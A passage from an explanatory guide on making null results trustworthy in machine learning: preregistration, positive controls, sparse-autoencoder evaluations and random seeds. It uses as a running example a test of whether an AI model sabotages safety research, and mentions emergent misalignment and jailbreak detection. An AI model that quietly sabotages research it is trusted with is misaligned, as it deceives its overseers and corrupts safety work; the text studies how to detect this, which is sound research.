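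Even an honest researcher who expects no effect will suspect a bug when the test shows an effect, change something and run the test again. When the first run shows nothing, the same researcher has no reason to look for a bug.

### What to write down

Suppose a team wants to test the claim from the previous section, that a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 sabotages safety research in fewer than 1% of scenarios. The table gives example entries for the team's registration and, for each entry, a way the team could reach a null result if it left that entry unspecified.

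| What to fix | Entry for the sabotage test | How the team could reach a null without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and direction | The rate of sabotage is below 1% | Switch to a related behaviour that never appeared |
| Model version | The snapshot's exact identifier and the dates of access | Try several snapshots and report the best behaved |
| Prompts | The full text of every template, and of the instructions to the simulated user and the grader | Drop the wording that provoked sabotage |
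| Seed | The number that selects the scenarios | Redraw the scenarios until none shows sabotage |
| Budget | Ten rewinds, and a maximum length for each conversation | End conversations before sabotage would begin |
| Exclusions | Only scenarios in which the software crashes | Discard awkward transcripts as unrealistic |
| Primary metric | Sabotage on any branch, with a third reader to settle disagreements | Count only the last branch |
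| Threshold | 1% | Raise it to fit the data |
| Stopping rule | Exactly 473 scenarios | Stop during a run of clean results |

A claim that two things hardly differ would have an equivalence margin in place of the threshold.

Vaccaro's template shows how exact some of these entries have to be. "GPT-4" is not enough to identify a model, because a company can release several versions under one name and may change a model's behaviour without changing its label. For a downloadable model, the entry should include a fingerprint of the file and any compression used. The prompts must be word for word, since small changes in wording or formatting can affect a model's behaviour. If another model grades the answers, its version and prompt should be registered too. The registration should also include the policy on retries, because retrying only after unwelcome answers biases the results towards those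 the team wanted.

The team should also register a verdict for every possible result. With 473 scenarios, zero or one case of sabotage rules out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, and the team can call the claim supported. Ten or more cases rule out a rate of 1% or less, and the claim is refuted. Two to nine cases are compatible with rates above and below 1%, so the result is inconclusive. Without that third category, a team that saw five cases might call sabotage "rare" and the claim broadly confirmed.

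The team can also learn how the test is likely to go by working out the verdicts in advance. If the true rate is 0.1%, the team has a 92% chance of finding the claim supported. If the true rate is 0.5%, the claim is still true, but the test will be inconclusive about two times in three. A team that expects a rate close to 0.5% can therefore find out that it needs more scenarios before running any.

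Some results should have no verdict. If the team hides known cases of sabotage among the transcripts and the grader misses most of them, a count of zero in the remaining transcripts doesn't show that they are free of sabotage. The team should state in the plan how many misses would make the test invalid.

### Pilot runs, dates and changes of plan

Researchers need to try some prompts before they can write a sensible registration. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used in pilot runs, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts may be fine, but readers need to know about it, since the researcher may have kept the fifteenth only because it gave the expected answer.

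For a boundary claim, the most important thing to disclose is whether any pilot run produced the effect. If one of fifteen pilot prompts led the model to sabotage its work and the team registered one of the other fourteen, the registered test could find no sabotage and still mislead anyone relying on it.

A team can register a set of prompts instead of a single one, along with a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro suggests rules such as taking the average or the worst case. The worst case suits a claim that no prompt in the set produces the behaviour, while an average suits a claim about how often the behaviour occurs. The team must then report the result for every prompt in the set. As Vaccaro notes, a study that names three models in advance and reports all three provides much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked.

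The plan can also contain branches, which let the researcher adapt, but only in ways the plan specifies. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher commits to giving the model more context if its accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and to using harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy exceeds 90%.

When experiments are cheap, a researcher can run them all in private, find a version that gives the desired null, and then register it. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because they make a hidden search more likely. The template asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. This can't prevent them from lying, but it makes a lie more embarrassing if someone finds out.

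Publishing the code, which is already common in machine learning, does not close the loophole either. Others can repeat the version the researcher reported, but they cannot tell from the code what versions came before it.

A better protection is to build the test from material that did not exist at registration. The team could take its random seed from a future public lottery draw, which would stop it from choosing a lucky set of scenarios. But the team could still learn the average rate in private, so a safer test would use new scenarios written by outsiders after registration, or a model released after that date.

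The plan's date has to be trustworthy. Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted date each plan and let researchers keep it private until they are ready to publish. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a machine learning team could save the plan in its code repository, which would fit how such teams already work. But whoever makes a commit can usually set its date, so an outside service should also hold a copy.

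Plans often need to change. Before the relevant data exist, the team can add a dated amendment that describes the change, gives the reason and states which results the team had already seen. A change made after the data exist is a deviation, and the team should report both the registered analysis and the new one, labeling the new one exploratory.

This partly answers the complaint that registration slows down exploration, since researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results. One machine learning student whom Hofman and colleagues interviewed worried that registration would have ruled out an earlier project on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The student then realised that the project had been exploratory and would not have needed a registration. Registration does constrain confirmatory work, where the team has to make decisions earlier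 than it would like and sometimes has to report an analysis it no longer thinks is best.

### Does registration change the results?

For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

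Registration may not account for the whole gap. Researchers choose whether to use the format, and they may use it for hypotheses they already doubt. The format also both limits what researchers can change and removes the journal's preference for positive results. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that fewer false positives, less selective publication or both contributed to the gap.

The evidence for preregistration without advance review is weaker. Vaccaro cites three psychology studies as early signs that the reforms are working. One of them compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects among the preregistered studies. The preregistered studies did tend to have larger samples, and more of them included a power calculation. Both improvements matter for a boundary claim, because a null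 result from a small sample is weak evidence.

All of this evidence comes from a field where researchers usually hope to find an effect, but a developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities hopes to find none. The same reasoning suggests that registration would make reports of no dangerous abilities less common, but these studies did not test that.

Hofman and colleagues studied how registration affects people's decisions. They gave six doctoral students in machine learning data from a survey of American teenagers and asked them to predict depression from the other answers. Each student had to register the outcome, the data, any transformations and the measure of success before training a model. The student then had to register the finished model and any changes to the first form before seeing how well the model did on test data the researchers had held back.

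Several students had to be reminded to commit to a choice, and would probably otherwise have tried several options and kept whichever worked best. One decided halfway through that there was a better way to fill in missing answers, but kept to the registered method. Yet when the interviewers asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could have made their final score misleading. Five saw benefits in the procedure. The sample was tiny, it came from one university, and the researchers were there to correct mistakes. Even so, the study suggests that a preregistration form does little for people who don't understand its purpose.

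Experienced advocates of registration can also get it wrong. In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that 16 new findings, made by four laboratories using careful methods including preregistration, replicated well. In *The reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry, presented the paper as good news for those methods. The centre's executive director was one of the paper's authors.

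In 2024 the journal retracted the paper. Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The journal stated that the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in their title, although they said in the paper that they had. It also cited "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman looked for the registrations of the pilot studies and found only a handful. Two reviewers had complained about missing details of the pilots before the paper came out.

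The case is poor evidence against registration, because the central analysis was never registered. It does show that when a paper claims to be preregistered, someone has to check the claim by comparing the paper with its registration. Hullman, who co-wrote the template the six students used, came away more sceptical. She advises researchers to register their studies if they find it useful, but not to expect registration to make the science solid.

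### Reviewing the plan before the results

A registered report also helps with boundary claims because it secures publication for a null result that reviewers might otherwise find dull. *Registered Reports*, an early article about the format, points out that a replication with high statistical power that finds no effect helps to locate the conditions under which the effect occurs, but that researchers have little incentive to publish one.

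Machine learning has tried the format on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, invited submissions for a 2021 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, after a trial in computer vision in 2019 and a pilot in 2020. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design, and the authors ran the experiments only after acceptance. The organisers hoped to weaken the incentive to beat the best existing score, which leads researchers to leave out failures that other groups then waste time repeating.

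Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist writing in *AI Magazine*, surveyed the twenty highest-ranked AI journals and found that none accepted registered reports, though eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data. At the time, the Center for Open Science listed more than 250 journals that accepted registered reports.

Gundersen concluded that journals should offer registered reports, though not for every kind of research. He considered several reasons why AI might not need them. His earlier survey had classed 81% of papers at the top AI conferences as experimental, which counters the objection that AI research is mostly theoretical. Researchers had also recently failed to reproduce many results in recommender systems and shown that many results in reinforcement learning could not be trusted, which counters the objection that the field is already rigorous. There are practical obstacles,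 however. An extra round of review takes time, most AI conferences have a single deadline, and researchers with new ideas want to publish before their rivals.

A named model may be out of date before reviewers finish with the plan for a registered report. An ordinary preregistration needs no reviewers, so it suits claims about a particular model better. A registered report makes more sense for a general claim that people will still care about several models later, such as the claim that a type of training never adds a certain kind of ability.

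Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication, but his own objections mostly persuaded him against it. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed experiment if the researchers were not competent, so someone skilled would have to review the entries, and that person's time might be better spent on other work. Some safety research is private. Some is dangerous to publish, and leaving it out of an otherwise complete registry could draw attention to the gap. A researcher who registered a dangerous experiment and then published nothing might also reveal something about the result. Scher thought that a cheaper measure, such as small grants for writing up negative results, might achieve some of the same benefit.

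These drawbacks are more serious for a field-wide registry than for a single claim. A developer that asks others to trust a particular boundary can register only the test of that boundary. If the details are dangerous, it can share the plan only with an outside evaluator.

### Registered predictions that failed

Registration is most informative when a prediction fails and the researchers report it. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, registered a null hypothesis and then found that it mostly did not hold.

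The study repeated an experiment by a researcher named Zhao, who wanted a way to tell, using little compute, when a language model has a maths problem wrong. At each step of the model's written reasoning, the method asks the model five times to finish quickly and give an answer. Entropy measures how much those answers disagree. Zhao found that the fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no relation to whether the final answer was correct. This result came from 300 school-level problems, one model and one seed.

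Cochran registered the plan on OSF before the confirmatory runs and named the exact versions of four downloadable models. In the plan, Cochran predicted that the correlation between the fall in entropy and a correct answer would be between −0.10 and 0.10. The prediction covered three of the models on two sets of problems, one at school level and one at competition level, and it held in two of the six combinations. For the model that Zhao had used, Zhao's null result held on the school problems, where Zhao had measured it, with a correlation of −0.02, but not on the harder competition problems, where the correlation was 0.41.

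The prediction could have been better designed, because it applied only to the estimated correlation and did not allow for an inconclusive result. In two of the four failures, the estimates were 0.13 and 0.16, and the 95% confidence intervals extended below 0.10. Under a rule with three verdicts, those two would have counted as inconclusive and the other two as refuted.

Cochran also disclosed several departures from the plan. The code left out a registered correction for multiple tests, but adding it later changed no verdict. The plan also called for comparing a filter for wrong answers with a simpler rule while both accepted the same share of answers. The code didn't keep the shares equal, and the comparison showed no clear benefit from the filter. When Cochran equalised the shares, the benefit became statistically significant on both of the registered sets of problems. The corrected analysis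 is closer to the registered plan, but Cochran chose part of it, a rule for breaking ties, after finding the error, so it is safest to assume that the benefit still needs a fresh test.

This single-author preprint has one run per combination, so its confidence intervals do not show how much the results would change in a rerun. The two clear failures would probably recur anyway, since their correlations were 0.37 and 0.41. Cochran also checked whether the second could be explained by a length limit, which had cut off 36% of the model's reasoning on the competition problems. With a higher limit that cut off only 3%, the correlation did not shrink.

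In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) committed to a risky prediction in a dated amendment. They used 761 training runs to study whether the arrangement of training data affects what a model learns. In one experiment, half the data gave answers in numerals and half spelled them out. Training on one half after the other pushed the model towards the style that came last, compared with mixing the two. Within one model family, the effect was larger in models that had learned the second style better when trained on it alone.

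The team registered the prediction that the effect would also appear in a model from another family. Before running the decisive comparison, the team measured how well this model learned the second style on its own. The score was low, so by the earlier pattern the effect should have been marginal. The team recorded this second prediction in an amendment and promised to report the outcome either way. The effect did appear, but it was 3.3 times as large as in the earlier model with a similar score, so the pattern does not hold across families. If the team had not written down the second prediction, it could have reported the large effect as a plain success.

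### Keeping a ledger of claims

Chen and colleagues also published a scorecard of all 26 claims they had registered, grading 18 as supported, 5 as failed, 2 as untested and 1 as mixed. Readers can see from it how often the team is wrong and which predictions it never tested, whereas an ordinary paper includes only the claims its authors chose to discuss.

This ledger also has weaknesses. Another passage in the same paper gives totals of 16 supported claims and 6 dead ones, and the paper does not explain why the two sets of totals differ. The people who made the claims also graded them, and they keep the itemised list in their own repository. A ledger is more useful if every published total comes from one dated copy and someone outside the team assigns or at least checks the grades.

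*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) presents a ledger for projects in which AI agents run experiments and draft the paper. Each claim has a status, such as planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden. A claim is admitted only after a program has checked for the evidence that the plan requires, and blocked claims stay on the list so that no one can drop them unnoticed. The ledger is kept outside the agent's conversation because an agent that could edit it could rewrite the history of its own claims. The program can confirm that a log file exists, but a person still has to judge whether the experiment was any good.

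That judgement matters because a team can register a bad test and follow it exactly. Cochran registered instructions for the models to put each reasoning step on its own line, but the registered program looked for blank lines between steps. One model, Mistral, followed the instructions, so the program excluded 14% of the school problems for that model.

Chen and colleagues had more trouble when they looked for their effect in real data. They carried out 40 training runs on public maths problems whose answers appear in two forms, such as 3/4 and 0.75. Every trained model seemed to favour the two forms almost exactly equally, which looked like a clear null result. But the registered rules ruled out interpreting the result if the control group showed an effect, and the control group's effect was more than four times as large as the team's estimate of the noise.

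The team traced the problem to the scoring program, which treated 3/4 and 0.75 as the same answer and so could not detect a preference between them. A check before training had confirmed that the two forms were different, but it compared them as text strings. The team now begins such experiments by training a model on one form alone, and continues only if that model scores at least twice as well on that form as on the other.

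## Showing that the test could have found the effect

Preregistering a test doesn't ensure that it can detect the effect, as Chen and colleagues found with their public maths problems. Before a team relies on a null result, it has to show that the test detects the effect when the effect is present.

### How a weak test produces a null

The table lists six common faults, what a team might notice if it had one of them, and a check that would expose it.

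| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Scores at exactly zero or chance, or identical in every condition | Run a case with a known answer through the whole procedure |
| Poor tuning | The best setting lies at the edge of the range the team tried | Widen the range, and give the method and its baseline the same number of tries |
| Insensitive metric | Good and bad systems get nearly the same score | Score a system that is bad on purpose |
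| Weak prompting | Transcripts full of refusals, misunderstandings or garbled answers | Read the transcripts, and ask outsiders to improve the prompt |
| Outdated model | A stronger model was available on the day of the test | Repeat part of the test on the stronger model |
| Too small a budget | Success is still rising when the attempts run out | Repeat part of the test with several times the budget |

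Some of these faults can look like a limit on how far a method improves. For example, low numerical precision can impose its own limit, and a team that tries too few configurations may miss a scaling law.

An insensitive metric is hard to notice because the scores look good. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that split a language model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept people can understand, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They often judge an SAE by how much of the variation in the model's activity it reconstructs.

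Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variation in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. But nearly all the variation lies along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs easily, and the SAEs missed 33% of the rest. These figures imply that an SAE that captured only that direction would still score about 99.9%. Testing such a useless SAE would have shown that it scores almost the same as a good one on this metric.

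The choice of grader can matter as much. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model answers several times, changing only the grading model and the rule for borderline scores. The share graded as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so a team with a 5% threshold could have passed or failed on the same answers.

### Positive controls

A team can test for several of these faults at once by planting the effect and checking whether its procedure finds it. For the sabotage test from the earlier sections, the team first decides on the smallest effect that matters, which might be a change to a safety experiment just large enough to reverse its conclusion, and then creates cases with effects of that size.

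The easiest way to show that the test could have found sabotage is to edit some transcripts so that they show the model sabotaging its work, and mix them with ordinary ones. This tests the grader and the human readers, but not the scenarios, which might never give a model a reason to misbehave. To test the whole procedure, the team needs a model that it knows will sabotage research in some circumstances, usually a copy it has trained to do so.

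Someone outside the testing team should plant the cases and keep the key. The testers then run the registered procedure unchanged, including the prompts, number of rewinds, grader and exclusions. They shouldn't know which cases are planted, because if they did, they would probably read those transcripts more carefully. The set also needs clean cases, because a grader that flags everything will catch every planted case.

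Suppose the testers detect 19 of 20 planted cases. The best estimate of the sensitivity is 95%, but 20 cases are too few to be sure of that. The lower limit is the sensitivity s at which 19 or more detections would happen only 5% of the time:

20s¹⁹(1 − s) + s²⁰ = 0.05, which gives s ≈ 0.78.

The result therefore supports a sensitivity of at least about 78%, at 95% confidence (one-sided). By the formula for an empty search, finding nothing with a sensitivity of 78% raises the probability that the effect is absent from 0.5 to 0.82. Taking the measured sensitivity of 95% at face value would have raised it to 0.95.

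Missed cases also raise the limit on the rate of sabotage. If the team finds no sabotage in 299 scenarios, it can rule out detectable sabotage at a rate of 1% or more. If the procedure may miss up to 22% of cases, the limit on all sabotage is 1% divided by 0.78, or about 1.3%. The 1% and 22% limits each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can be only 90% confident in the combined figure.

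Some tests need higher sensitivity. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that experiments on how much AI helps people do harm have at least 95% power at the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. To demonstrate 95% sensitivity, a team would have to detect 59 out of 59 planted cases, or 92 out of 93.

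These calculations assume that the planted cases are independent and resemble the real ones. If the planted cases are easier to find than the real ones, the control overstates the test's sensitivity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity out of 3,200 known features and checked how many of them four types of SAE recovered. They used 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to practice than earlier tests of this kind, which used about twice as many.

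When all the planted features were equally common, one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE), TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. A team that had planted only equally common features would have thought that TopK missed almost nothing. TopK's recovery rate for rare features was below 43%, because the SAEs found almost only the most common ones.

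A model trained to sabotage research may likewise do it more clumsily than one that hides its intentions. The team can plant cases at several levels of subtlety, report the sensitivity at each, and limit its claim to the levels at which it catches nearly all of them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a team with no confirmed cases of sabotage, such as Souly and colleagues, can only guess what real sabotage would look like.

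### Calibrating the instruments

Positive controls are especially useful when researchers measure a model's internal activity, because a faulty measurement still produces a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six such failures from a research program on how models decide to refuse harmful requests.

One experiment tested whether a model's refusals draw on its moral concepts. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in the space of a model's activity, so the experiment measured how much of the refusal direction lay within the space of known moral directions. As a positive control, it held out each moral direction in turn and measured it against the others. The held-out directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 that 5% of random directions exceeded. Because the test could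 not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score for refusal was no evidence that refusal was unrelated to morality.

This happened because activity at the point where the model decides varies along only about 15 effective dimensions, so a random direction overlaps with almost anything. The same result occurred in Qwen at another point in the text, where a single dimension carried 59% of the variation and raised the threshold for random directions to 0.92. Rescaling the dimensions often fixes the second fault, but not the first.

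Another null result came from testing cases that had no room to change. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request, to see whether the model would switch from refusing to complying. The model switched in none of the 7 cases, which suggested that reasoning could push it towards refusal but not away from it.

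Seven cases are so few that the upper limit on the true rate is 43% by the rule of three, or 35% by the exact formula. The model had also been refusing these requests as firmly as it could, so a weak influence might have made its refusals less firm without changing its answers. In a test with excuses ranging from weak to strong, the strong ones changed 6 of 10 answers, and 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

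When an intervention gives erratic results, measuring a second outcome can show whether the intervention works. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, swapping internal activity between pairs of requests had erratic effects on refusal. The same swaps changed the model's moral judgments consistently, so the swapping worked. The effects on refusal were erratic because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests.

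A control with a known total can expose a bug. Reblitz-Richardson added up the contributions of a model's parts to its refusal direction. The sum should have equalled the whole but came to 3.05 times the whole, because the calculation had left out a rescaling step. The original check accepted any sum above 0.90 times the whole, so it missed the error. The new check adds an upper limit of 1.10, and the corrected calculation gives 0.9999.

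In another case, two models differed by 1.03 on a measure of how one-sided their decisions were, but the measurement came from a layer by which one model had already decided. At an earlier layer, the difference shrank to 0.26. The sixth failure was a false alarm about a large outlier in Llama, which did not affect the place where the model decides.

All of this evidence comes from one person's research program, and each failure appeared in only one or two of four models, so nobody knows how common these faults are elsewhere. But the checks take little work. Reblitz-Richardson also calculated from saved data that repeating one experiment could not settle its question at any feasible sample size, so he did not repeat it.

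### Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had failed a practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. The team trained detectors on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the test on new kinds of prompt.

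The baseline was a linear probe applied directly to the model's activations. The team expected it to do well on familiar prompts but hoped that a classifier using only a few SAE features would do better on new ones, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. The team scored each detector by how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training data and handled familiar prompts well, but did clearly worse on new ones.

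Part of the reason was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activity. After the team trained the SAEs further on chat data, the gap was still 0.039.

This null result is stronger than most because the team had reasons to want the method to work. Its members had invested heavily in SAEs and had released a large public set of them. After disappointing first results, they suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they retrained them from scratch, trained existing ones further and tried several variations. Further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The probe's near-perfect score was also a positive control for the task, since it showed that the model's activations contained the information.

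But the same score left SAEs almost no room to do better, so the test could show that they were worse than the baseline or about as good, but not that they were substantially better. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. From one feature, they learned that only the harmless examples contained questions, a difference that a linear probe might otherwise have learned to exploit. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this cleaning put SAEs at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

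Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 classification tasks. They asked whether adding SAEs to a set of five standard types of classifier would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They picked an SAE in 14 tasks, and having SAEs available slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

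In some other uses, SAEs looked promising until the team improved the baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but said their own results would not have justified this without the negative results from other groups. They did not think SAEs were useless, and they warned that fundamental flaws are very hard to tell from fixable ones. Google DeepMind later described a wider move to "pragmatic interpretability", in which the team measures progress on practical tasks.

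Some critics argue that the tests used SAEs for the wrong job. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a known concept than the original activity, so a probe trained on labelled examples starts with an advantage. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out that the main negative results concern concepts the researcher names beforehand. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes readers click on a headline. If they are right, the negative results hold for concepts named beforehand but don't show that SAEs are useless.

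Other researchers have looked for the fault in SAEs themselves. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods could recognise new combinations of known features in artificial data. SAEs failed, but a classical method given the correct features succeeded almost perfectly at every scale, so the task was possible. The classical method also failed when it had to use features that an SAE had learned, so the learned features were at fault. With features from a different learning method, the classical method beat TopK SAEs on all eight real datasets for the model Gemma-2-2B.

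Delisle and Tan repaired one flaw by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which reduced the error on the remaining variation by up to 33.9%. The same fix probably wouldn't change the DeepMind result, because DeepMind used a version of Gemma 2 9B and the flaw was much milder in that family of models.

Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to doubt positive results as well. They compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 for editing facts in a model, against 0.72. If random features do nearly as well, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's real features.

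The evidence supports a narrow boundary claim, that the SAEs available in early 2025 do not reliably beat simple probes at detecting concepts the researcher has specified. To claim that SAEs are a dead end, researchers would have to test better SAEs, and test them on discovering unknown concepts.

### Outdated models and missing settings

A null result about "AI" may be about an old model with its best features switched off. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often this is possible. In a preregistered audit, they used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their test.

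The comparison used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, and this gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Changing the assumed delay from zero to a full year lowers the median gap from 14.84 points to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median was 3.52. Researchers who report dates may be more careful than most, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole, but the median paper is behind in every version of the calculation.

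Papers also leave out settings that strongly affect performance. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Among papers on such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts included this setting. Only 1.18% of full texts listed every applicable setting. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contain conclusions about AI in general.

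One illustration of how the losses add up starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a test of fixing real software bugs and applies nine downgrades, such as removing tools, which lower the estimated score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and those three also switch to older models, so the final figure is a rough guess.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the best models than papers with positive conclusions did, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. This did not support their registered prediction that negative papers would use especially old models. Using older models still weakens negative claims more than positive ones, because a newer model can probably do whatever an older one can, but an older model's failure is little evidence that newer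 ones will fail.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so their audit doesn't show that any particular result would change with a better model. They also estimate that their search missed about 40% of eligible papers. But a reader who sees "AI cannot do this" usually can't tell from the paper whether a better model with better settings could do it. A team making a boundary claim should therefore test the best model it can get, as well as name the model, date and settings.

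### How much effort is enough

Teams have little reason to tune a method well when they expect it to fail, or when it is the baseline for a new method they are promoting. The simplest protection is to give the method and the baseline the same tuning budget. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each type of classifier and chose among them using validation data.

Giving each method the same number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Ten tries cover the single setting of logistic regression well but very little of the range of XGBoost, a more complex method with eight settings. Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the baselines five types of classifier and the SAE features only one. A team could instead equalise computing time or staff hours, as long as it registers which one it will use. If one method was still improving when its budget ran out, both should get more.

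The team should also log everything it tried, including pilot runs, abandoned prompts and settings that crashed, so that readers can see whether the search covered the settings most likely to work. Each entry needs only the date, the exact settings and the score, which a program can record automatically.

Before the confirmatory test, the team should invite advocates of the method to propose settings, and should include their proposals in the registered plan up to an agreed budget. Advocates know which settings matter, and they will find it harder to dismiss a failure if they helped design the test. If nobody responds, the team can report that it asked. Any proposal that arrives after the results requires a new test.

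A critic can always say that the team should have tried harder. No amount of effort could answer this objection to a claim that a method can never work, so a boundary claim includes the budget. For example, "No SAE classifier matched the linear probe after 50 configurations and 200 hours of computing" would still be true if someone later succeeded with 5,000 configurations, though the boundary wouldn't extend to that larger budget.

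A team could spend an afternoon on a method and truthfully report that an afternoon was not enough, so the stated budget should also be at least as large as the one available to the people the claim is about. For a claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack, that means what a serious attacker could spend. For a claim that a research method doesn't work, it means what a competent group would spend before giving up.

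## Repeating the experiment across random seeds

Training involves chance at every stage, so the same code and data can produce one model that shows an effect and another that doesn't. A claim that a training method never causes some behaviour covers every model the method might have produced. A team that tests a single trained model has checked only one of these, even if it tuned the method well and ran positive controls.

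Fine-tuning a model (training it further) to write insecure code can make it express violent or deceptive views on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for this effect in 12 open models, using two seeds for each and comparing a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. In two models, the insecure version was significantly more misaligned with both seeds. In three others, the difference was significant only with the second seed. A study using only the first seed would therefore have found the effect in 2 of the 12 models, rather than the 5 found with the second.

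### What a seed changes

| Stage | What the seed changes | What stays fixed if the team repeats only this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The initial weights and the order of the data | The code, data and settings |
| Fine-tuning | The initial values of any new weights, and the order of the examples | The pretrained model as well |
| Reinforcement learning | The choice and order of problems, and the answers the model samples while practising | The model at the start of this stage as well |
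| Testing | The answers the model samples | The trained model as well |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts, so a lucky early attempt can change what it learns from later. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three such runs that started from the same model. The seed selected 8,000 training problems, set their order and controlled the rollouts. Final accuracies differed by at most 0.9 points.

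Asking a finished model the same questions again changes only the last row of the table. The new answers show how much that model's answers vary, but not whether a second training run would have produced a model that behaves differently.

During pretraining, the initial weights and the data order seem to contribute about equally to the variation between models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained five models with different initial weights, five with different data orders and five with both varied. The standard deviations of their prediction errors were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. Five models give only a rough estimate, but fixing either the weights or the data order apparently removes little of the variation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that the two equally influenced how models handled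 unfamiliar inputs, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed the same.

Changing the seed may not change every source of randomness in a run. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a setting in the code kept the seed from reaching the program that shuffled the data, so all three runs started with different weights but used the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats its standard deviations as lower bounds.

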